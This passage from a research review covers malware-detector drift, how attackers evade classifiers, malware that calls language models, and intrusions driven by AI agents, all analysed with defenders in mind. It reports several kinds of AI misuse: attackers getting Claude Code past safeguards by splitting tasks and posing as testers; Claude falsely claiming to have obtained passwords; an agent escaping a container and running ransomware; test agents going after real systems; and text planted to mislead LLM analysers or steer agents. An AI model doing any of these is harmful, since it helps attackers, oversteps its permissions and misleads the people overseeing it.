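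Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a measure of aging, area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in the k-th test period and N is the number of periods, then

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

Suppose a classifier has F1 scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 in four successive periods. The averages of neighboring scores are 0.90, 0.775 and 0.65, and the mean of those three averages is the AUT, 0.775. A classifier that scored 0.775 in every period would have the same AUT, so AUT doesn't show whether a classifier is still getting worse. Anyone deciding when to replace a classifier also needs its score for each period.

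Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A neural network using DREBIN's features reached 0.64, although DREBIN was ahead in the first few months. MaMaDroid would have looked like the strongest of the three based on the best published scores.

### The decline in recent benchmarks

A malware classifier's performance can decline quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

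Two newer benchmarks track the decline over more than a decade. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 because AndroZoo had too few valid entries. About 37% are malicious, spanning 1,380 malware families, or groups of related samples. Members of the same laboratory built a successor, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), with 858,859 apps from the same years. LAMDA has only static features, which come from reading an app's files without running it. McNdroid adds a graph of which functions call each other and records of what each app did in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

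The table gives F1 scores for LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. Haque and colleagues trained it on data from 2013 and 2014, except the last month of each year, which they used as test data for the first row. Kamol and colleagues trained it on 2013 data and tested it on 2014 data for the first row. The last column gives the score for the best combination of feature types in each period. These combinations were chosen after the results were known, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

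| Test period | LAMDA | McNdroid, static | McNdroid, sandbox | McNdroid, call graph | McNdroid, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to training | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

On LAMDA, classifiers' scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. A classifier trained years earlier may do better on one year's samples than on the previous year's, perhaps because older malware families come back.

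However, part of the last drop is an artifact of spatial bias, this time from too little malware rather than too much. LAMDA has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, alongside more than 44,000 harmless ones in each year. The classifier wrongly flagged about 1.3% of harmless apps in the later years. At that rate, it would raise about 580 false alarms on the 2025 apps, so its F1 would be only 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious ones.

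The share of malware that a classifier misses doesn't depend on this ratio, and it also rose as Android malware changed. LightGBM missed 1.7% of malicious apps close to the training period, 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% in 2018–2025, averaged over the years. Its false positive rate meanwhile fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

Haque and colleagues think the false positive rate stayed low because harmless apps behaved more consistently over time. Kamol and colleagues' later measurements make this doubtful, since the features of harmless apps moved further from their 2013 values than those of malicious apps did. The classifiers may have learned to recognize features of 2013 malware and treated anything without them as harmless. That would keep the false positive rate low however much harmless apps changed, as long as they didn't start to resemble the old malware.

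Features recorded by running the apps in a sandbox aged at least as badly as static ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that behavior is harder to change than code, because many of McNdroid's 17,483 sandbox features record domain names, file paths and command strings, which a malware writer can easily change. These features are closer to the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain than to the top, even though they describe a running program. A detector can therefore use behavioral data and still depend on superficial traces.

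### Windows files and the malware that antivirus products missed

Malware classifiers aged far less on a large benchmark made up mostly of Windows programs, though over a much shorter time. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,238,315 files in six formats over 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024. A LightGBM classifier trained on the first 52 weeks caught 94.5% of malicious files from the last 12, at a false positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues concluded that the classifier's features resist a few weeks of drift.

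The average score is a poor guide to performance on unusual files. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies only within the same week, so the test files may include close relatives of training files from earlier weeks. A third of the malicious files also belong to only 12 families. The advantage this gives the classifiers is realistic, because deployed detectors also encounter many variants of common malware.

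Joyce and colleagues therefore tested two harder groups of files. One contains 2,709 files from 75 families that appear only in the test period. The other, the "challenge set", contains 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that five or more unrelated products flagged at least 30 days later.

LightGBM's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.997 on the ordinary test set, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the challenge set. This measure falls when malware is rarer. Half of the ordinary test files are malicious, compared with about 1% in the new-family test and 2% in the challenge test, so the drops from 0.997 overstate how much harder those two tests are. The share of malware can't explain why the challenge set was harder than the new families, because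 malware was rarer in the new-family test.

Belonging to a new family was therefore less of an obstacle to detection than whatever had hidden the challenge files from antivirus products. This fits Alalawi's finding that a classifier can catch a new network attack if the attack doesn't look harmless. Deliberate evasion may explain why the products missed some of the challenge files, but the dataset doesn't record the reasons.

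### Setting uncertain files aside

One remedy is to let the classifier decline to decide. In 2017, researchers proposed a system called Transcend that quarantines files unlike the training data until a person can examine them. Its successor, Transcendent, by Barbero and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. It gives each new file a score for how poorly it fits the class that the classifier chose. With DREBIN, a file fits poorly if it lies close to the boundary between malicious and harmless.
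2. It compares this score with those of earlier files of the same class. The p-value is the share of earlier files that fit equally poorly or worse. If only 2% of them do, the p-value is 0.02.
3. It quarantines the file if the p-value is below a threshold for that class.
4. It accepts the classifier's decision on all other files.

Barbero and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. They used the 2014 data to choose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted files while rejecting less than 15%. Without rejection, the AUT was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on how they divided the training data. On the accepted files alone, it was between 0.76 and 0.95.

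The improvement required quarantining about 26 apps a day, or roughly 800 a month, and the rate rose as the classifier aged. Barbero and colleagues and Pendlebury and colleagues both cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day, so the load is manageable if the company has nothing else to label. However, the higher AUT excludes the quarantined files. Rejection doesn't make the classifier better at recognizing new malware, and a person still has to find the malware in quarantine.

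The results depended heavily on the score used to reject files. When Barbero and colleagues rejected files by the classifier's probability, the AUT on accepted files was at best 0.53. Alalawi's network classifiers had the same weakness, labeling unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence.

The original Transcend looked better than it should have because its Android test imitated drift by combining two separate datasets. By one measure of the distance between training and test data, this artificial shift was more than three times as large as the natural shift in Barbero and colleagues' data, and larger shifts are easier to detect.

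### Retraining on a few new labels

The other main remedy is to retrain the classifier on newer files. Its main cost is labeling, since someone has to determine which of those files are malicious. In active learning, the system chooses the files whose labels should help most. A simple version picks those on which the classifier is least certain. If p is the estimated probability that a file is malicious, the uncertainty is

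U = 1 − max(p, 1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5. Every month an analyst labels the most uncertain files, the engineers add them to the training data, and the retrained classifier handles the next month.

Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with rejection and with labeling every file. The table shows how many files people would have to examine over two years, and the resulting AUT.

| Remedy | Files to examine | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
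|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Reject files with low stated confidence | 10,283 for DREBIN, 3,595 for MaMaDroid | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the most uncertain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label the most uncertain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labeling 1% of the files, about 30 a month, gave DREBIN more than half of the improvement that labeling all of them would have given, and labeling 5% gave about 85%. Labeling all 3,000 files a month would exceed the average company's estimated capacity. Even with every file labeled, DREBIN stayed below the 0.91 from the shuffled test because each month's malware differed from that of earlier months. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, again reports that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

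Chen and colleagues tried to make each label more useful. They trained a neural network to place apps on a map, with members of the same malware family very close together, other malware fairly close, and harmless apps far from the malware. A new app counts as uncertain if the network's confidence in the predicted label is low or if that label conflicts with those of nearby apps on the map. The design addresses a weakness of an earlier method, which placed many apps from new malware families among the harmless ones.

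On apps from 2012 to 2018, a classifier without updates missed 38% of malware on average. Chen and colleagues' method reduced this to 15% with 50 labels a month and 9% with 200, with a false positive rate of about 0.5%. On apps from 2019 to 2021, the method still missed about 28% with 50 to 200 labels a month, and 21% with 400. Kamol and colleagues ran the same method on McNdroid's static features with 400 labels a month, and F1 fell from 0.96 close to the training period to 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. The LightGBM classifier without updates scored about half that in the last period.

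These experiments probably overstate the recovery. Chen and colleagues simulated the analyst with VirusTotal labels collected years later, so the analyst had the benefit of hindsight. A company has to label files when they arrive. If it had relied on first-day antivirus results, it would have added the files in EMBER2024's challenge set to its training data labeled as harmless.

Letting the classifier label its own training data avoids paying analysts but carries a similar risk. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a system that does this, over two years. Its performance was mediocre but stable until the last four months, when wrong labels made the classifier worse and it then produced more wrong labels. *Trident* (2026) still describes active learning with expert labels as the predominant technique against drift.

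### Whether any benchmark marks AI-written malware

None of these benchmarks records whether a language model wrote a sample. LAMDA lists each app's hash, label, family, number of antivirus detections and month. EMBER2024 has tags for behavior, file properties, packing tools (which compress or disguise a program), exploited vulnerabilities and threat groups. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) uses a collection of real malicious scripts and human-written descriptions of them to test how well language models can produce such scripts in a laboratory. It doesn't show which malware in circulation came from a model.

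Dates are a poor substitute for knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a malware sample. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that research on drift needs reliable timestamps and many samples over a long period. EMBER2024 dates a file by the day someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, which may be later than the day its author wrote it. Even if the dates were exact, malware from 2025 would be an unknown mix of human and AI work, and LAMDA has only 23 malicious apps from that year.

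The F1 score of Chen and colleagues' classifier fell 23 points in six months on apps from 2021 or earlier, before language models could have written much malware. A fall in detection rates after language models became common would therefore not be enough to show that AI caused it. To isolate an effect of AI, researchers would need to know which samples a language model wrote and compare them with human-written samples from the same months, using a classifier trained before either group appeared.

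## Malware altered to escape detection and malware written by language models

Malware writers evaded detectors long before language models could help them. Feng and Sakurai note that an attacker can defeat signature matching just by encrypting or encoding the malicious part of an attack. Trained classifiers are harder to fool because they weigh many features at once, and most research on adversarial evasion is about them. That research is a useful baseline for judging what language models add, provided its results hold for working malware.

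### Altering numbers and altering a program

Before a classifier assesses a program, software turns the program into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. In DREBIN, the Android classifier from the previous section, each number is 1 if the app has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can therefore simulate evasion by changing the numbers, which is called working in feature space, but this doesn't produce a program that could infect anyone. They can also change the program itself, which is called working in problem space.

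Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. In a simplified version of their notation, z is a program, φ is the conversion to features, x = φ(z) is the feature vector, and the classifier flags the program if its score h(x) is above zero. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to the numbers such that

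h(x + δ) < 0.

This search is easy for someone who knows the classifier's internals. They can calculate the gradient of h, which shows how much a small change in each feature would move the score. A problem-space attack looks for an alteration T of the program such that

h(φ(T(z))) < 0.

For images, the two problems are nearly the same, because the features are pixels and an attacker can set each pixel separately. With software, an attacker usually can't convert a feature vector back into a program, because many programs share the same vector and many vectors match no program.

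The altered program must also meet four conditions:

- The attacker has to be able to make the alteration automatically.
- The program must still do what it did before. Researchers check this with tests, since no general method can prove that two programs are equivalent.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The alteration must survive any cleaning that the defender does before classification, such as deleting unused code.

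Meeting these conditions changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. A new function call, for example, may need supporting code that has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, written η, so the real program ends up at x + δ + η. DREBIN's score is a weighted sum, so with weights w it becomes

h(x + δ + η) = h(x) + w·δ + w·η.

Suppose a malicious app scores 3 and the attacker's chosen changes are worth −4. Those changes alone would lower the score to −1, and the app would pass as harmless. But if the supporting code adds 1.5, the app scores 0.5 and the classifier still flags it. Such side effects can also lower the score, but nobody can generally calculate them in advance, so a careful attacker aims well below zero.

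Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same limits on the features. The reverse holds only if the attacker can make every permitted feature change in a real program. A feature-space test therefore shows the attacker's best case. If the attack fails in that test, the defender is safe from this kind of evasion, but a successful attack shows only that evasion may be possible.

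### Why many early results were weaker than they looked

Pierazzi and colleagues cited a count of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. About 40 dealt with malware, and many of those altered only the feature vectors that represent programs to a detector, not the programs themselves. Their success rates were measured on vectors that may not correspond to any working program. The network evasion tests by Zaro and by Atif and Ali have the same limitation.

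Pierazzi and colleagues found weaknesses in some earlier studies that altered real programs. Grosse and colleagues only added entries to the file in which an Android app declares its permissions, and a defender could remove those entries by looking for permissions that the app never uses. Rosenberg and colleagues left traces that simple checks could find without machine learning. Yang and colleagues may have changed what the apps did, which could explain why many of their altered apps failed.

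Real malware can still be altered to evade classifiers. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack meant to satisfy all four conditions, which added working pieces of harmless apps to malicious ones and removed nothing. They tested it on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They produced thousands of altered apps, each taking a few minutes on average.

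Two features of the test favored the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier, including its training data and learned weights, on the principle that a defense shouldn't depend on secrecy. Both classifiers also examined only an app's files. Since the attack leaves the malicious code in place, a detector that records what the app does when it runs would have a better chance of catching it.

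### What real attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples, and analysts had to sort them by hand.

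The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks. Most of the detector's errors therefore came from distribution shift rather than from attackers calculating how to fool it. But the sample includes only pages for which the detector's output was uncertain, so it excludes any page that an attacker got the detector to misclassify with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

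Their other cases concern conditions that attackers face but that an academic test against a single model leaves out. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks that come in bulk, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The final decision takes time, so a spammer may not find out quickly which message failed or why.

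The research also makes it hard to judge how much money or effort an attack takes. Papers usually count queries, the number of times the attacker tries an input on the detector. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. An attacker short of time might therefore prefer the third-place team's attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

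Similar doubts apply to attacks reported outside the laboratory. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by MITRE. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and that the systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even harder when the detector keeps changing, which earlier reviews had not considered.

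Attackers rarely use gradients, but they can evade classifiers without them. They can make random changes and keep whichever work best, which is how *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an adversary who doesn't calculate gradients. *A No-Defense Defense* considers simple changes made with no knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) points out that malware altered to evade one model can also evade another, so an attacker can practice on their own classifier.

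### Defenses tested against attackers who adapt

Defenses against evasion often fail against attacks designed specifically for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) retested nine defenses recently accepted at a leading machine learning conference and got around seven. Some of the defenses had worked only by making the gradient useless to standard attacks. Inputs that fooled the model still existed, and attacks designed for that kind of defense found them. The study concerned adversarial examples in general rather than malware. A closer example is Sec-SVM, a malware detector designed to make evasion harder, which failed against Pierazzi and colleagues' attack.

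*How to Train your Antivirus* hardens classifiers by training them on malware altered through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The alterations are made in problem space, meaning to the malware itself, because a defender who trains on altered feature vectors may spend effort on programs that can't exist. The hardening covers only the alterations that the learning program can make.

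Whether a defense is worth its cost depends on who is attacking. *A No-Defense Defense* argues that most defenses against gradient-based attacks on network detectors cost a lot and bring little benefit. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. That seems right for a company choosing what to buy today, but it relies on attackers' skill and time remaining scarce, and language models could change that.

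### Testing malware that a language model has rewritten

Attackers already use commercial coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompt logs that Talos collected from attackers' machines running these tools. Researchers can learn from such logs what attackers ask for, but they need a separate test to find out whether the resulting code is harder to detect.

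*LLMalMorph* (2025) tests whether language models can generate variants of existing malware, and its measurements show how easily such a test could mislead. It defines the detection rate as the share of antivirus products on VirusTotal and a similar service that flag a variant. A variant counts as still working if it makes the original's calls to system functions in the same order, even if it also makes other calls. The study then calculates how many of the variants with a lower detection rate than the original still work.

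The threat depends on how many variants are detected less often and how many of those still work. For example, if a model writes 100 variants, 40 have a lower detection rate than the original, and only 10 of those 40 still work, reporting the 40 alone would overstate the threat fourfold. The size of the drop in detection matters too. If 50 of 70 products flagged the original and 40 flag the variant, the detection rate has fallen from 71% to 57%, but anyone who runs one of those 40 products is still protected.

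A variant passes *LLMalMorph*'s test of whether it works only if it makes the same system calls in the same order as the original, so a detector that looks for that sequence and tolerates extra calls should still recognize it. A language model could evade such a detector by reaching the same goal through different calls, but the test would count that variant as broken. A study that used only this test would therefore provide little evidence about whether language models can disguise malware's behavior, as opposed to its code.

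Ordinary tools that encode or encrypt a program can also lower its detection rate, so a lower rate for malware rewritten by a language model doesn't show that the model was needed. A fair test compares the detection rates of two versions of the same malware, one rewritten by a model and one disguised by such a tool.

### Malware that calls a language model while it runs

Malware can also request some of its code from a language model after it reaches the victim's machine. It runs whatever comes back, so the code may differ each time, and a defender who examines the file beforehand won't find it there. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported malware of this kind for the first time. The table covers four families from that report and HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026. The last column lists parts of each program's activity that stay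 the same even if the generated code changes.

| Malware | What the model does | Status | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own script | Experimental | Sets itself to run at startup, copies itself to other drives |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Used against Ukraine | Sends the collected data to the attacker's server |
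| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's machine for more passwords and keys | Used in attacks | Uploads what it steals to a public code repository |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Research prototype | Encrypts files |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that fetches and starts more malware | Probably a proof of concept | Downloads a program and runs it |

One version of the PROMPTFLUX malware was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. In the samples that Google examined, however, the author had switched off a self-modification function, and the malware couldn't break into a device or network. PROMPTSTEAL is stronger evidence that attackers use language models in malware, because Google says it was the first malware it saw querying one in a live operation. Google attributes PROMPTSTEAL to APT28, a Russian government-backed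 group. The model made a modest contribution, writing short commands for tasks that malware has long performed with commands written in advance.

PROMPTLOCK shows how easily a prototype can be mistaken for a real threat. The security company ESET found it on VirusTotal in August 2025 and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then recognized it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. It doesn't work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. ESET updated its post on September 3 but still called it the "first known case of AI-powered ransomware", which is defensible for a prototype but easy to misread. Malware collections built from VirusTotal may contain other prototypes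 that nobody has claimed.

HONESTCUE is better designed to avoid detection. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the malware runs the generated code in memory, so a scanner that checks files on disk finds no trace of that stage. Its requests to Gemini also look harmless out of context, so they are hard for the AI provider to catch. Google suspected that the malware came from a single developer or small group of limited sophistication, and reported seeing no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experiments like this one.

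Google was more concerned by May 2026. That month's edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. The model therefore chooses the malware's actions as it runs, as well as generating text. The operators can remotely replace the program's servers and Gemini access keys, so blocking the known ones may not stop it for long. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its own app store.

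Malware that calls Gemini is probably overrepresented in these reports because Google can observe the use of Gemini directly. The descriptions of these families also don't give detection rates from before and after the use of AI, so they show what attackers are trying but not how often it works.

### How much stays recognizable

Attackers can now produce new code with almost no effort, which largely defeats signatures based on known files, but signatures were already easy to evade. PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewriting, if it worked, would use a language model to do what encoding tools have done for years. The greater change may be that attackers who lack the skill to disguise malware can now have a language model do it for them.

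The more hopeful reading is that an attack remains recognizable by its behavior, the infrastructure it uses and the way it reaches the victim. The support is strongest for behavior, because every program in the table still has to do something on the machine that a behavioral rule could cover, whatever code does it. Such a rule may not exist, though, and it might also fire on legitimate software, since backup programs copy documents and installers download and run files.

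The online services a program connects to are a weaker sign of malware than they used to be. A program that calls a language model has to connect to one, and Google has disabled the accounts and other assets behind several of these families. But a growing amount of ordinary software connects to the same services. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange, loads its images from a legitimate AI app-building platform, which makes network filters less likely to block it. Google advises looking for a combination of signs, such as a newly registered website that sends data to a legitimate database service. An attacker who runs a model on their own server would also escape the AI provider's notice.

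Attackers who use a commercial model expose themselves in a new way. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information, which no detector on a victim's network would have had, to disrupt the campaign.

The evidence is mixed on whether detectors catch the phishing messages used to deliver malware. Microsoft reported in September 2025 that it had caught a phishing file whose code had apparently been disguised using AI, but one success doesn't show how many similar files got through. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were discovered only because recipients reported them. The study doesn't attribute these messages to AI, but it shows that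 phishing could already get past layered defenses. Language models also remove the clumsy grammar that once made many phishing messages easy to recognize.

AI-written malware sometimes contains signs that a language model wrote it. CANFAIL, which Google linked to Russian activity against Ukraine, has comments identifying blocks of code as unused filler. LONGSTREAM, from the same activity, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to pad the program with innocent-looking actions. COINBAIT's log messages all begin in the same distinctive way. Defenders can write signatures that match these quirks, but an attacker can remove the quirks in minutes, which puts them near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. A machine-written style also doesn't indicate malice, because ordinary developers use the same coding tools.

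Some attackers now also target AI-based detectors. FRUITSHELL, which Google has seen in real attacks, contains text intended to mislead security tools that use a language model to analyze code. This form of adversarial evasion does not require gradients or a feature vector, because the attacker can use plain language to try to mislead the model.

Google's earlier reports focused on single malicious programs. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together. A detector facing such a framework has to recognize a whole intrusion rather than one malicious file.

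## Intrusions run by language model agents and what detectors saw of them

In an agent-driven intrusion, a language model agent chooses and carries out most of the steps, usually after a person has picked the target. The company that runs the model can read the attacker's requests, but everyone else sees only commands and network connections and has to work out from those whether a model, a script or a person produced them.

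### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

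The evidence came from Anthropic's records of what the group asked Claude to do. The group's software divided each intrusion into small tasks, such as testing whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. These tactics worked for a while, and Anthropic detected the group only through its sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the campaign and banning accounts.

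Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this is a rough figure because it gives no formula for it. The estimate rests mostly on speed. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests and performed several operations a second, too fast for anyone to direct by hand. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

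The report doesn't say whether any target's own detectors raised an alert. The best clue is that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and extracting data from databases. Defenders have known such tools for years, so signatures and behavioral rules had a fair chance of detecting them. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and trying a wrong password leaves a failed login in the victim's records.

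An AI company can detect such a campaign only if enough of it passes through that company's models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect attackers to divide the work among several providers or run a model themselves. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It also cites an experiment in which two models used together produced malicious code in 43% of attempts, compared with 3% for models used alone.

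### Twelve cloud calls from eleven addresses

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The attacker broke into a server running marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. The attacker found two cloud access keys there, used them to fetch a login key for another server, and from that server copied an entire internal database.

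Sysdig's records include the commands, the cloud requests and the addresses they came from. The attacker sent requests through a cloud service that kept changing their source address, so 12 requests for stored secrets came from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. A rule that assumes each attacker uses one address, and fires when an address requests more than five secrets in a minute, would have missed this because no address made more than two requests. The same limit applied to each access key would have triggered an alert, because the attacker used only two keys and must have made at least six requests with one of them.

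That failure had little to do with AI. As Clark acknowledges, sophisticated scripts also work fast, run in parallel and spread their requests over many addresses. The harder question is whether someone wrote the commands beforehand or a model composed them during the attack. Clark gives four reasons to think it was a model:

- The attacker copied specific tables from a database that nothing on the server identified, including one called "credential".
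- A comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands put separators between results and cut off long output, which helps a program that has to read the results and has limited room for them.
- Later commands used values from earlier output, such as a password the attacker had just found in a file.

The table name is weaker evidence than Clark suggests, because the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the first one and may have taken the name from that list rather than guessed it. A well-written script could also have produced the separators or reused the password. The comment is harder to explain without an agent, because a script has no use for it and a person would be unlikely to type it while running eight login sessions from six addresses in under two minutes. Together the signs make an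 agent likely, but nobody outside the attack saw the model.

Clark's timeline of the attack runs for about 69 minutes, although he says the whole attack took under an hour. The attacker searched the first server for passwords and keys within 30 seconds of connecting, then paused and made the first cloud request 62 minutes later. The rest of the attack took less than six minutes. An alert about the search would have given a defender an hour to cancel the keys, while an alert about the cloud requests would have come only minutes before the database was gone. Clark doesn't report that any alert stopped the attack.

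### A container escape and a ransomware attack

On May 29, Sysdig recorded another agent breaking in through marimo, which this time was running inside a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent checked for ways out of the container, gained control of the host machine and read its password file. The agent then used a stolen token to copy the secrets stored in Kubernetes, the software that manages a company's containers.

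The agent revealed itself by following instructions planted for it. An error message referred to another address on the server, and the agent requested that address. A person would probably have skipped over the reference. The agent also tested its method of delivering code by sending the word "hello" before it sent anything harmful. Its commands had the same kind of separators as the commands on May 10.

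Clark writes that the techniques are well known and that detectors on the host machine already cover them, but doesn't list any alerts. A rule that fires when a program inside a container starts another container with full access to the host should work whether the attacker is an agent or a person. With an agent, though, the alert may not leave time to respond. Sysdig adds that human attackers rarely use this chain of steps because it takes considerable expertise. If so, the right rules may have existed for years but rarely been tested on real attacks.

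In Sysdig's best-known case, which it named JADEPUFFER, an agent broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building software on language models, and from there attacked a separate company's database server (Clark, 2026). The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and several databases, and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data.

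The records consist of more than 600 pieces of code that the agent sent through the Langflow server, along with some of the results. Much of the code contained comments explaining why the agent had chosen a target. The agent also corrected its own mistakes. When it failed to log in to an administrator account it had created, it sent a fix for the incorrectly stored password 31 seconds later. The ransom note is more ambiguous evidence. Its Bitcoin address is a standard example from developer documentation, which a model could have reproduced from memory, but it is also a working wallet that the operator might control.

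Nobody has published what the database owner's detectors recorded. Clark writes that "none of the individual techniques" were novel or sophisticated, and some relied on weaknesses known since 2020 or 2021. A behavioral rule on new scheduled tasks could have caught the one the agent created on the Langflow server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes. There may have been fewer repeated failures for a rule to count, because the agent tended to change its approach after an error. Brandefense (2026), another security company, notes that the whole account comes from a single vendor and that no government agency or independent authority had confirmed it.

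An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what AI models can do, provides better evidence of a working detector. AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, and some of the agents targeted real people and systems. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alert supports Sophos's argument that defenders can watch the channels through which data leaves. However, a test machine has few harmless reasons to use Tor. The agents also shared instructions and passwords through GitHub, which programmers use all day, so an alert on every connection to that site would be useless at most companies.

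### Decoys that recognize agents

A honeypot is a decoy system set up only to be attacked. It has almost no legitimate visitors, so its owner can treat nearly all activity on it as hostile. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted one to look for AI agents, putting decoy servers on ten internet addresses in several countries. They worked at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

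The servers hid instructions for language models in their welcome message, files and command output. A simple attack program ignores such text, while a person may read it but needs several seconds to respond. Reworr and Volkov therefore looked for visitors that followed the instructions and typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Speed alone couldn't identify a language model agent, because most ordinary attack programs were just as fast.

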